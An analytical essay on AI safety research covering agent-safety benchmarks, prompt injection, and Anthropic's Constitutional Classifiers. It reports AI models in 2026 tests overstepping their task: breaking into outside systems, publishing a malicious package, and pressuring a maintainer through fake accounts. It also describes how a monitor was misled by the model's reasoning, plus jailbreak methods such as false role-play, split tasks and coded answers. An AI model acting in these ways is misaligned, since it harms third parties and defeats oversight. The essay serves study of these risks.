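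Models did worse when the danger arrived gradually. In a test by Bisconti and colleagues, a simulated office worker asks an agent for a series of ordinary edits to company files and later slips in a dangerous one. The test has 157 such sequences and counts a failure only if the agent leaves a file in a state the researchers had defined as unsafe, whatever the agent says.

Nine models failed 44.4% of the time overall. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed least often, at 20.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite most often, at 92.9%. Both are small, cheap models, so the average may not reflect how often the best agents fail.

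The software that connects a model to its tools also affected how often the model failed. GPT-5.3 failed only 3.8% of the time when it ran inside OpenAI's Codex, but it also did less of the harmless work. An agent that does nothing will look safe in a test that counts only harm, so researchers need to report both the harm an agent does and the harmless work it completes.

Passing one benchmark is weak evidence that an agent is safe. Chen and colleagues took three agent benchmarks, including AgentHarm, and turned the failures in each into short safety rules. They added the rules to an agent's instructions and then generated new situations with the same tools. The agents still behaved unsafely in more than 20% of the new situations. Because these situations were designed to go wrong, the figure doesn't measure how often agents fail in ordinary use. But it suggests that a developer could fix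 every problem in a benchmark and leave many similar ones unfixed.

### An espionage campaign run largely by an agent

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a real case of agentic misuse. In mid-September 2025, the company detected an operation by a group it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It broke into a handful of them.

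People chose the targets and approved the main decisions, such as whether to break in and which data to take. Claude looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work by itself. It bases this partly on the pace of the requests, which at times reached several per second, faster than any person could work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a human operator for two to ten minutes.

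Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse this kind of work, so the attackers had to disguise the attack. They claimed to work for cybersecurity firms and to be running a defensive test. Their software also split the attack into small technical jobs that each looked legitimate, and gave them to copies of Claude without revealing the overall purpose.

Defenders of jailbreak research can point out that lying about who is asking and why is one of the oldest kinds of jailbreak. Anthropic calls the role-play "the key", and a model that detected the deception might have stopped the campaign at the start. That is a good reason to study how models respond to false claims about a user's purpose.

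Critics can reply that the small technical jobs would look out of place on a list of harmful requests such as AdvBench, and that a judge who read a single answer might have found nothing wrong with it. Refusals did not stop the campaign. Anthropic noticed it because the activity went on for so long, and then spent ten days tracing it, banning accounts and warning victims. Tests of single messages can't measure how well a company detects and responds to a campaign like this.

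Anthropic can see only what people do with its own models, and its account does not name the victims. The company also has an interest in appearing vigilant and technically impressive. But the account includes some unflattering details about Claude, which often exaggerated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work. The attackers had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully automated attacks.

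Anthropic has continued to publish reports on misuse. Malpedia, a catalogue of malware and hacking groups, links 37 groups to one from September 2026, but the list doesn't show how many of them used agents in this way.

### The Binance theft

Attackers stole about $6.34 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October 2026, and some of the AI involved was Binance's own. According to Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews, AI Tool* (2026), Binance says the attackers had spent months getting into its systems. *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack* (Roberts, 2026) attributes the theft to North Koreans.

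Binance says a tampered download for developers, a fake recruitment process and its internal AI tools helped the attackers reach the devices of engineers who worked on its wallets, EconoTimes reports in *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026). Cabral (2026) reports in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* that Binance has since rebuilt systems and retired credentials connected with those engineers.

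The headline of Landymore (2026), *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened*, attributes the theft to "vibe coding", or letting AI write software with little human checking. That puts more blame on AI than Binance's account does, since the fake interviews and the tampered download are old methods that don't require AI.

The Binance incident may not have been prompt injection. Attackers can also hijack an AI tool by taking over the account or computer it runs on, as they would with any other program. Binance's disclosures still show that an AI tool with access to sensitive systems can be useful to an intruder.

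In the espionage campaign, the attackers were Anthropic's customers, so Anthropic could monitor their accounts and ban them. At Binance, the attackers used the company's own tools against it. Limiting what those tools could access and checking the software that engineers downloaded might have helped Binance, but making a public chatbot better at refusing probably would not have.

### Prompt injection was not neglected

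The complaint that researchers ignored agents is weakest for prompt injection. Greshake and colleagues described prompt injection attacks on language model applications in 2023, the same year GCG appeared. Two widely used tests for these attacks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, came out in 2024, before AgentHarm. InjecAgent reports that GPT-4 followed the injected instructions 24% of the time, or 47% with a stronger version of the attack.

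Prompt injection has also been a priority for people who protect real software. OWASP, a foundation that publishes security guidance, put it first in its 2025 list of the ten main risks for language model applications (cited in *SPIDES*, 2026, a paper on protecting browser agents). *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers and found that most defences for agents targeted injection.

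Some of this work has moved away from teaching models to recognise bad instructions. *SPIDES* uses information-flow control, in which software tracks where each piece of information came from and restricts what an agent can do with it. The agent might then be allowed to use a web page's text in a summary but not to choose who receives an email. This protection draws little on research into chatbot refusals, because it limits the damage even if the model follows a planted instruction.

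It is hard to tell how vulnerable current models are. When Li, Fung and colleagues ran both injection tests on twelve models, ten of them, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, resisted InjecAgent's attacks in all 50 cases. But those two models, along with Gemini 3.1 Pro, failed AgentDojo 100% of the time.

Li, Fung and colleagues think the 100% figure is real, because highly capable agents follow every instruction they read and because the models ranked similarly in most of AgentDojo's simulated workplaces. But a scoring mistake, such as a reversed scale, would also give consistent rankings, so someone should repeat the test before anyone relies on the result. InjecAgent's zeros may understate the risk, since its attacks date from early 2024, and Nasr and colleagues showed that tests using old, fixed attacks can badly underestimate what a determined attacker can do.

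### Did chatbot habits move to agents?

Many of the people who first tested agents came from chatbot research. Souly led the work on StrongREJECT, and Andriushchenko worked on JailbreakBench. Three of the four people who introduced GCG helped write *AgentHarm*, and two of the four helped with the browser study. Edoardo Debenedetti worked on JailbreakBench and led AgentDojo.

Tests of agent safety have reused some methods from chatbot research. Kumar and colleagues took 54 of their 100 requests from existing chat benchmarks, often adding an instruction to email or post the result. For nearly half of the requests, the judge assessed the text that the agent typed, as in chatbot tests. AgentHarm lets the agent take many steps, but the attacker sends only one message, so in that respect it is still a single-turn test. Andriushchenko and colleagues list this among its limitations.

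The wider field is more varied. Li, Fung and colleagues reviewed 40 benchmarks for agent safety published between April 2023 and March 2026, and sorted them by the source of the danger:

| Source of the danger | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Harmful material in the agent's surroundings, such as planted instructions | 13 |
| Interaction between several agents | 9 |
| Incentives or task design that reward breaking a rule | 8 |
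| The agent's own tendencies, such as resisting shutdown | 6 |
| A user who asks for something harmful | 4 |

They conclude that the field is biased towards external dangers. Of the 40 benchmarks, 17 cover malicious users or harmful surroundings, nine cover interaction between agents, and only six directly test the agent's own tendencies. This fits the idea that security researchers kept looking for attackers. Li, Fung and colleagues point to several tests in which agents did harm without being attacked.

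The bias is real but easy to exaggerate. The eight benchmarks on incentives also have no attacker, so 14 of the 40 (35%) test what an agent does under ordinary pressures or of its own accord. Agentic misuse has the fewest benchmarks, with four about malicious users. It is the category most similar to chatbot jailbreaks, so we would expect it to have far more if researchers had simply copied jailbreak tests.

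Agent research seems to have inherited chatbot research's ways of measuring safety more than its choice of subject. Twelve of the 40 benchmarks use attack success rate or a close variant as their main measure, and Shahriar and colleagues found no other measure that allows comparisons across studies. Twenty-four of the benchmarks measure only safety, so they can't distinguish a careful agent from one that refuses everything or is too incompetent to do harm. Evtimov, who criticised jailbreak research in 2025, worked with colleagues on WASP, a test of web agents. Planted instructions at least partly succeeded in up to 86% of cases, but the agents often failed to finish what the attacker wanted. Evtimov and colleagues called this "security by incompetence", which will not last as agents improve.

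In other ways, agent researchers have improved on chatbot tests. Of the 40 benchmarks, 28 use fixed rules to score results, such as checking whether a file changed or money moved, which avoids many disputes over what counts as a harmful answer. Only seven use a language model as the judge. But 34 of the 40 run in simplified, isolated settings and only one uses live systems, so their results may not match what happens in a real office.

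### How quickly did research on agents grow?

The main defence of the field is that researchers turned to agents when agents became useful. Li, Fung and colleagues count two agent-safety benchmarks in 2023 and 40 by early 2026, with the fastest growth in 2025. OpenAI released its browser agent Operator in January 2025, and by September spies were using Claude Code. Judging by these dates, safety researchers were not far behind the companies releasing agents.

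Researchers were slower to study the misuse of agents. AgentHarm came out 15 months after AdvBench. Andriushchenko and colleagues noted that millions of people could already use ChatGPT with web search and a tool for running code, but that agents were still poor at long tasks. In a 2023 benchmark of agentic misuse, agents might mostly have failed for lack of skill. Developers could still have learned from it, before they put agents on sale, that refusals in chat would not carry over to agentic tasks.

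Researchers may have moved to agents because agents mattered or because AgentHarm and AgentDojo had made them easy to study, and we can't tell which from the growth in 2025 alone. In September 2024, running AgentHarm's public tasks once with GPT-4o cost only $1 to $4 and took about ten minutes. But Li, Fung and colleagues were counting new benchmarks, not papers that reused old ones, and new benchmarks can take a lot of work to build. Andriushchenko and colleagues wrote every AgentHarm task by hand because tasks written by language models were poor and unrealistic. Researchers who only wanted easy work could have kept using AdvBench.

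## Did jailbreak research draw effort away from misalignment?

Jailbreak research has probably drawn little effort away from misalignment research, because many people who write jailbreak papers would not have studied misalignment instead. But critics are right that misalignment needed more attention. During security tests that came to light in 2026, several models attacked people and companies that had nothing to do with the tests. Nobody had jailbroken the models or asked for those attacks, and better refusal training would not have removed the causes that investigators suspect.

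### Attacks that nobody asked for

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems. Each model was doing a "capture the flag" exercise, in which it had to find a hidden piece of data on a fictional company's network. It was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error in the tests, which an outside company had built, gave it access.

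In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed the package. One leaked its login details, which Mythos 5 used to enter a security company's live database.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. An internal research model broke into an outside system but stopped when it identified its target as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other people's systems after trying and failing to abandon its task.

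Anthropic had at first mostly blamed the faulty setup, because the models kept describing the internet as a simulation. After a closer look, it concluded that the models were also misaligned in two ways: "biased reasoning", or interpreting evidence in whatever way justified carrying on, and recklessness, or continuing a task even when this could do harm.

The best evidence of bias comes from comparing Mythos 5's judgements during the incident with those of separate copies of the model. Anthropic showed the copies the outputs that Mythos 5 had seen, one at a time, and they judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised such signs only about 1% of the time. The model could recognise the signs, but rarely did so while it was busy with the task.

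Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the last thing it read was a reminder restricting it to the systems named in its task, but only 40% of the time when three steps of its own work came after the reminder.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in July 2026. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, and the models' cyber safeguards were off. Its technical report, which Willison quotes, records 19 instances of unsanctioned action across 122 attempts at two exercises. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

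In the most serious run, Mythos 5 sent malicious code to a stranger's open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt failed, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed this run in a simulation. On long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of a model's earlier work with a summary. The researchers edited the summary to add up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually agreed, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but it kept attacking in every run even with all 16. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still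 attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models on 100 other simulated exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32% and Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%. Astra's figure is hard to interpret because the model usually wrote, correctly, that the results it was given were fabricated.

Newer Claude models did much better, with 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. But they also suspected far more often that they were in an alignment test, which may be why they behaved better. In Anthropic's own simulation, which covered a wider range of severe actions, such as faking an identity, Mythos 5 took such actions in 82% of runs, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about a third.

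### Why better refusals would not have removed the causes

In these incidents, the testers had made a legitimate request, and a model that refused it would only have failed the exercise. The harm came from the methods the models used, often many hours into a run. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) reports that AISI drew the same distinction, between people who deliberately misuse a model and agents that exceed their permissions.

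Mythos 5 also had the knowledge that refusal training relies on. When researchers interrupted it to ask, it could often state that an attack would hurt a real person, but that knowledge did not control what it did next.

The suspected causes lie in how companies train models to finish tasks. Anthropic found no single root cause, but it identified one decision that probably made Mythos 5 worse. It had built some training tasks that were impossible to complete properly, where the model was rewarded only for accepting failure. Anthropic left these tasks out of the final version's training because there was weak evidence that they made the model lazy, and because employees found the version without them much more usable. It now calls leaving them out a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained with more of these tasks averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where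 1 is best, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

Järviniemi and colleagues similarly suspect that training may have favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the task, whether or not the evidence supports it. They did not have detailed information about the training, and they describe their evidence as indirect.

However, safeguards against misuse could have limited the damage. Anthropic's filters for cyber misuse, which the testers had switched off, would have blocked the company's three main incidents. They would also have blocked the whole test, because the instructions for the exercise triggered them. But even when given only the models' actions, the filters flagged more than 40% of the steps. Research on misuse can therefore help contain a misaligned model, even if it doesn't correct the misalignment.

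### The streetlight argument

Long before these incidents, some alignment researchers complained that their field avoided its hardest problems. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, John Wentworth (2024) argued that most safety researchers work on easy problems instead of ones that could decide whether humanity survives.

Wentworth's main explanation is a selection effect. Suppose two newcomers get short grants. One studies how to make a model reveal what it knows, realises after a few months that she is getting nowhere, and leaves to work on governance. The other studies debate between AI systems and produces small but visible results. A funder can easily see that the second newcomer is making progress, but can't easily tell whether the work matters, so the second newcomer keeps getting money. After enough rounds of this, most people left in the field are working on easy problems, even if nobody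 intended that.

Wentworth thinks there is also a psychological cause. When researchers notice the hard part of a problem and cannot see where to start, they switch to something easier, then find a reason why the easier work is useful.

This describes jailbreak research well, since an attack success rate is a very visible result. But Wentworth was not writing about jailbreaks, and the example of easy work is debate, which is alignment research. If the argument is right, it also applies to much of the work that critics of jailbreak research want more of, and a jailbreak researcher who moved to alignment might only be moving to another easy problem. Wentworth proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical skill of a postdoctoral physicist, a standard few jailbreak researchers would meet, and letting them form a mostly separate community.

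Wentworth also assumes that most of the field is working on the wrong problems, saying that a proper case for this would run to hundreds of pages, and concedes that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones. The post therefore explains how a field could go wrong but doesn't show that this one did.

Others share some of this frustration but still see good reasons to do accessible research. It may be the most useful technical work available until people know what future systems will look like. It trains people to run experiments, and they can move to a better problem when one appears. Experiments on real models also earn more respect from other machine learning researchers than theory does. And the first disasters might come from systems that resemble today's.

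The 2026 incidents support that last reason, because the systems that did the damage were language models with ordinary tools. A sceptic could reply that future systems will combine many models with other software, which may catch the mistakes of any one model. Detailed knowledge of how a particular chatbot fails would then soon be out of date. Training people in experiments is a good reason for jailbreak research only if those people eventually move to work on misalignment.

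### Would the effort have moved?

Fewer jailbreak papers would lead to more misalignment papers only if the same people, money and reviewers moved to misalignment research. Suppose researchers had written 100 fewer jailbreak papers, and a misalignment paper takes either the same amount of work or twice as much. The table shows how many misalignment papers the field would have gained if the researchers behind 10 or 50 of those papers had switched.

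| Papers whose authors switch | New misalignment papers, same work | New misalignment papers, twice the work |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 100 | 10 | 5 |
| 50 of 100 | 50 | 25 |

If a misalignment paper takes twice as much work as a jailbreak paper, the field gives up 20 jailbreak papers for each new misalignment paper in the first case and four in the second. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the value of the jailbreak papers. If they were small variations on GCG that added no new knowledge, giving up even 20 of them for one misalignment paper could be worthwhile. Five more papers would also add noticeably to the 28 conference papers that Silva and Oduro found on scheming, control, dangerous capabilities and biological risk.

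We don't know which assumption is closer to the truth. Some leading jailbreak researchers clearly can switch to misalignment. Alexandra Souly, who led the StrongREJECT study, helped write AISI's investigation of Mythos 5. Nicholas Carlini, who worked on *The Attacker Moves Second*, is an author of Anthropic's September assessment. Jacob Steinhardt, an author of *Jailbroken*, worked on an investigation of rogue agents by the research organisation Transluce. Järviniemi and colleagues cite the last two works.

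The two subjects can also compete for the same team's time. In its list of articles, UK AISI credits its Red Team with a study of misalignment in November 2025 and a new automated method for universal jailbreaks in February 2026. Members of that team also tested whether four models would sabotage safety research if an AI company used them as coding assistants. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, reports no confirmed sabotage.

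But these people are not typical authors, because they are experienced and some of them work at organisations with special access to models. Most recent safety papers have no visible link to a specialist safety organisation, and many of their authors may be more interested in security or machine learning than in misalignment. If nobody would publish their jailbreak papers, they might study privacy or image generation instead. So 10 in 100 seems more realistic to me than 50, though neither figure comes from a survey.

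There is little evidence on whether funders chose jailbreaks over misalignment. In February 2026, UK AISI announced the first 60 projects of its Alignment Project, whose total funding had reached £27 million. At least one large fund is therefore reserved for alignment, which gives jailbreak researchers who want funding a reason to switch to it. Open Philanthropy's 120 credits in the AI Safety Research Tracker don't show how much it spent on either subject. Measuring displacement would require comparing the applications that funders rejected with the ones they accepted.

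Displacement would matter most for charitable funding. AI companies have a commercial reason to fund jailbreak tests, so donors who fund the same tests may be paying for work that companies would have paid for anyway. The same is now true of some misalignment research, because companies don't want to sell agents that break into other people's computers. It is less true of research on problems that may only appear in much more capable systems.

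The three leading machine learning conferences accepted twice as many safety papers in 2025 as in 2024, so jailbreak papers were not competing with misalignment papers for a fixed number of places. They may still have used up the time of reviewers who could judge both.

Anthropic did not mention a shortage of people when it explained its own failure. Before the incidents, it had not been following biased reasoning closely, and it had never tested a security exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no permitted solution. After learning of the problem, it scanned about 481 million transcripts for similar cases. More outside research on misalignment might have warned the company earlier. But its decision to drop the training tasks was a choice between alignment and a more usable product, and did not involve jailbreaks.

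### Jailbreaks as evidence about alignment

Some people don't see jailbreak research as competing with misalignment research, because a jailbreak shows that training failed to produce the behaviour a developer wanted. "Don't help people do obvious, serious harm" is a simple rule. Training data contains many examples of it, and companies have spent years training models to follow it. If a model can explain the rule but still breaks it when a request is oddly formatted, developers have little reason to be confident about subtler rules.

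The Mythos 5 replays strengthen this argument. A jailbroken chatbot can represent a request as harmful while answering it, and Mythos 5 could describe an attack as harmful while continuing with it. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. This is similar to the "mismatched generalization" that Wei and colleagues proposed in 2023 as an explanation for jailbreaks. If the resemblance is more than superficial, jailbreak research provided an early warning of the problem that took little effort to obtain.

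The objection is that failing under attack and having unintended goals are different problems. A bank clerk who pays out money on a forged signature has made a mistake but isn't a thief. Similarly, a model that believes a false story about why someone needs dangerous information may be applying reasonable values to false facts. This doesn't apply to every jailbreak, since a strange format or a string of gibberish gives the model no false belief that would justify its answer. Still, a jailbroken model does what its user wants, whereas the models in the 2026 incidents did things that neither the developer nor the user wanted.

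A model could therefore resist every known jailbreak and still cheat on a difficult task, or be vulnerable to many jailbreaks and never cause harm unprompted. Researchers could check how closely jailbreak resistance and misalignment are related by testing the eight models from AISI's simulated exercises against jailbreaks. If the models that resisted jailbreaks best also left outsiders alone in the exercises, jailbreak tests would provide some evidence about misalignment. The result would be rough because there are only eight models, and some of them treated the exercises as a possible test.

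### Models that supervise other models

A stronger reason to connect the two subjects is that companies use models to grade and monitor other models. If the graders and monitors are easy to fool, a model can earn rewards during training for fooling its grader, and monitors will miss the behaviour they are supposed to catch.

Anthropic found an example of the second problem when it ran one of its monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, but it flagged about 50% when Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning and left only the messages, actions and results. The claim that everything was simulated had misled the monitor too. As far as anyone knows, Mythos 5 did not write its reasoning to deceive a monitor, so a model that tried to might mislead one even more.

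A misaligned agent can also attack other models. In AISI's incident, Mythos 5 tried to use prompt injection on other people's coding assistants. Adversarial robustness would have protected those assistants whether the attacker was a criminal or a misaligned model.

This is a good case for robustness research, but it supports only some jailbreak papers. A monitor has to resist pages of plausible reasoning from a capable model, and a coding assistant has to ignore instructions in the material it reads. Finding another way to make a small chatbot answer an AdvBench request helps little with either. Anthropic recommends red-teaming monitors against biased reasoning, and jailbreak researchers already have many of the skills to do that.

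### Which benchmarks measure safety?

Defenders of jailbreak research can also point out that some work that better fits the name "alignment" may not improve safety at all. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether popular safety benchmarks measure anything beyond how capable a model is. If they don't, a company can present a more capable model's higher score as progress on safety, which is the practice the title refers to.

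The researchers combined the results of 12 ability tests into one capabilities score for each of 26 chat models. They chose the combination that captured as much of the difference between models as possible, which was about 71%. For each safety benchmark, they then calculated:

capabilities correlation = correlation across models (capabilities score, safety score)

Ren and colleagues used Spearman's correlation, which compares how the models rank on capability with how they rank on safety. A result of 100% means the more capable model always scores as safer, and a negative result means more capable models tend to score as less safe. They treated anything below 40% as low.

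| Benchmark | What researchers use it to study | Capabilities correlation |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Supervising models on hard tasks | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of moral norms | 82.2% |
| MT-Bench | Alignment with human preferences | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Supervising models on hard tasks | 77.7% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful and power-seeking choices in games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Repeating the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |

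A researcher who switched from jailbreaks to improving scores on one of the first four benchmarks might mostly be helping to make models more capable. But Ren and colleagues mention methods that made models much more robust without necessarily making them more capable. The AgentHarm results also suggest that resistance to jailbreaks doesn't simply follow from capability. Mistral Large 2 and the largest Llama-3.1 model are both large and capable, but only the Llama model resisted a particular jailbreak template.

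This supports the case for jailbreak research less than it may seem to. Ren and colleagues warn that a low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good, and a jailbreak test can have one and still use a poor judge or harmless requests. The benchmarks with high correlations also cover only part of alignment research. MT-Bench measures which answers people prefer, and that has little to do with whether an agent will attack a stranger to finish its task.

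The two benchmarks on which more capable models did worse are closer to what critics of jailbreak research care about, because they measure how a model tends to behave instead of what it knows. These results date from 2024 and may not apply to newer models, but they are a reason to study such tendencies directly instead of expecting them to disappear as models improve.

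## Has jailbreak research helped prevent real misuse?

Jailbreak research has probably made the best-protected models slower and more expensive to misuse, but nobody has published evidence of how many attacks it prevented. The argument that it prevented any rests on four claims: models can give people real help with weapons or hacking, some people would use that help, safeguards stop those people or slow them down, and jailbreak research improved the safeguards. There is good evidence that models can help and that some companies' safeguards have improved. There is much less evidence about how many people would use a model to cause serious harm, or how much the improvement depended on published research.

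### Can models give dangerous help?

In *Jailbreaking*, an undated article for the security company Blue41, Van hamme accepts the objection that jailbreaks reveal little that people could not find elsewhere. He expects this to change as models become more capable, and newer tests suggest that it has.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes a study in which people without a scientific background wrote laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Those who used leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing workable instructions, compared with those who had only the internet. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 34% of the AI group would have.

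Workable instructions are still a long way from a weapon. AISI also says that novices with a language model can succeed at difficult laboratory tasks, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. But determined novices may have asked more questions, so this correlation doesn't show how much the model helped.

The evidence on hacking is more direct because researchers can let a model attack a simulated network. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step attack in two of ten attempts. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI cautions that its simulated networks lack some protections of real ones, such as staff who respond to an attack.

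### How many people try?

The espionage campaign that Anthropic uncovered in 2025 shows that capable attackers use commercial models and lie to get past refusals. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), an announcement by the research organisation FAR.AI, says people have also used models to help plan terrorist attacks and design explosives, but gives no details. Companies choose which cases to publish and rarely say how many suspicious accounts they examined, so their reports prove that misuse happens but don't show how common it is.

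The largest study of ordinary conversations doesn't fill this gap. In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) collected 2.2 million conversations from public datasets. They labelled 110,229 of them (5%) as jailbreak attempts and 36,288 of those as successful.

The 5% is not an estimate of misuse, because these labels came from software that scores how toxic a text is. If the user's side of the conversation scored above a threshold, it counted as an attempt, and if the model's side did too, the attempt counted as successful. This method could count a user who swore at the chatbot as an attacker but would miss someone who politely asked how to grow a dangerous pathogen. Some of the conversations also came from hacking events where the organisers had invited people to attack the models.

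Creo and colleagues tested whether jailbreak attempts were more sophisticated than ordinary messages, using measures such as length, variety of vocabulary and predictability in a sample of about 104,000 conversations. Only three of 36 comparisons showed even a small difference. In the one dataset that covered a period long enough to track changes, the complexity of users' messages stayed about the same, while the models' answers became less toxic in June 2023. The researchers attribute the drop in toxicity to updates of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

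They conclude that ordinary users are not in an escalating arms race with AI companies. This is plausible, although a short, plain sentence can contain a clever trick that none of these measures would detect. If most people who attempt jailbreaks do nothing elaborate, fairly simple safeguards could stop most of them. But someone planning an attack with a biological weapon would be a very unusual user, and we can learn almost nothing about such a person from averages over millions of conversations.

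### How Constitutional Classifiers work

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse requests for help with weapons and runs separate filters that can block an answer when that training fails. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described the first version of these filters, one that checks the user's messages and one that checks the model's answers.

Training the filters starts with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, it permits explaining high-school chemistry but forbids explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training writes requests and answers of both kinds. Anthropic then varies these examples by translating them, rewording them and putting them in the style of known jailbreaks. It also gives a model descriptions of known jailbreaks and asks it to invent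 new ones. Anthropic trains the filters on all this material, together with harmless requests that teach them what to let through.

After each token Claude writes, the output filter estimates the probability that the finished answer will be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold. This helps against attacks that disguise the request, such as GCG's strings of gibberish, because the answer may still be recognisably dangerous.

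### Early tests of the filters

Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could find a universal jailbreak for a prototype. They estimate that 183 people actively took part and spent between about 3,200 and 7,400 hours in total. The testers had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of their 113 reports described a way to get answers to all ten with even half the detail an unprotected model would give.

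The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website, which made it far too strict for a commercial product. Willison also objected to the goal of the contest, because he thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap.

Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because a complicated project has many steps, and a beginner needs reliable help with nearly all of them. The most successful tester got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If an attacker had a 60% chance of getting the details of each step, independently of the others, the chance of getting the details of every step would be 7.8% for five steps and 0.6% for ten.

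This calculation shows why partial protection can be valuable, but it probably overstates the protection, because attackers can try again, get a missing step from another source or already know some of the steps. It also doesn't apply to harms that need only one answer, and Willison's objection is right about those.

Anthropic then trained a more practical version of the filters to block information about chemical weapons. In an automated test, attacks succeeded 86% of the time against Claude alone and 4.4% with the filters. The filters raised the share of ordinary conversations that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 in a sample of 5,000, but this increase was not statistically significant. They also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

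A week-long public challenge in February 2025 was a harder test. Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get the model to answer eight questions it was meant to refuse. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four people then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

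Anthropic points out that a real attacker would have found this harder. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal might have to test the instructions in a laboratory. The company also left the filters unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have investigated accounts that kept triggering them and fixed the weakness.

### The 2026 version

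Further testing showed that attackers could exploit the separation between the two filters. They could scatter a forbidden request through harmless-looking material, or have the model answer in coded language that made sense only alongside the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) responded in *Constitutional Classifiers++* with a filter that checks the question and answer together.

That filter required a lot of computation, so Anthropic added a lighter first check, called a linear probe, that reuses calculations Claude has already made while producing its answer. The probe looks for patterns in the model's internal state that are associated with harmful content. It passed about 5.5% of traffic to the larger filter, and the system then combined the two scores to decide whether to block the answer. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this added about 1% to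 the computation required.

In a month of testing on real traffic, the new system flagged 0.05% of requests. Anthropic advertises an 87% reduction from the original system's 0.38%, but Cunningham and colleagues also list a rate of 0.073% for the last-generation system they used as their baseline. The reduction from that baseline was about a third.

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts to jailbreak the final system. They found no universal jailbreak and one serious weakness, meaning an attack that got detailed enough answers to more than five of the eight test questions. They had found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the older system, so the rate per attempt fell by almost three-quarters.

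These numbers are too small to establish how much the filters improved. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 serious weaknesses on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The filters also protected different Claude models, and the questions and prizes changed between some of the tests. The evidence for lower costs is stronger, and they matter because a company is unlikely to keep a safeguard that makes its product much slower or more expensive.

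A bounty can also miss jailbreaks that other people find. No participant found a universal jailbreak for an intermediate version of the system, but Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty found one using automated tools and substantial effort.

### From Claude Opus 4 to Fable 5

Anthropic began using the filters in May 2025 as part of its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, a set of stricter precautions for models that might give people serious help with such weapons. In *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, Anthropic announced a new bounty for the filters on Claude Opus 4 and asked people to report any universal jailbreak they saw online that produced information about biological threats.

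The filters later allowed Anthropic to release a model it would otherwise have considered too dangerous. In April 2026, it had restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June, it added filters for hacking, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. If a filter flags a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

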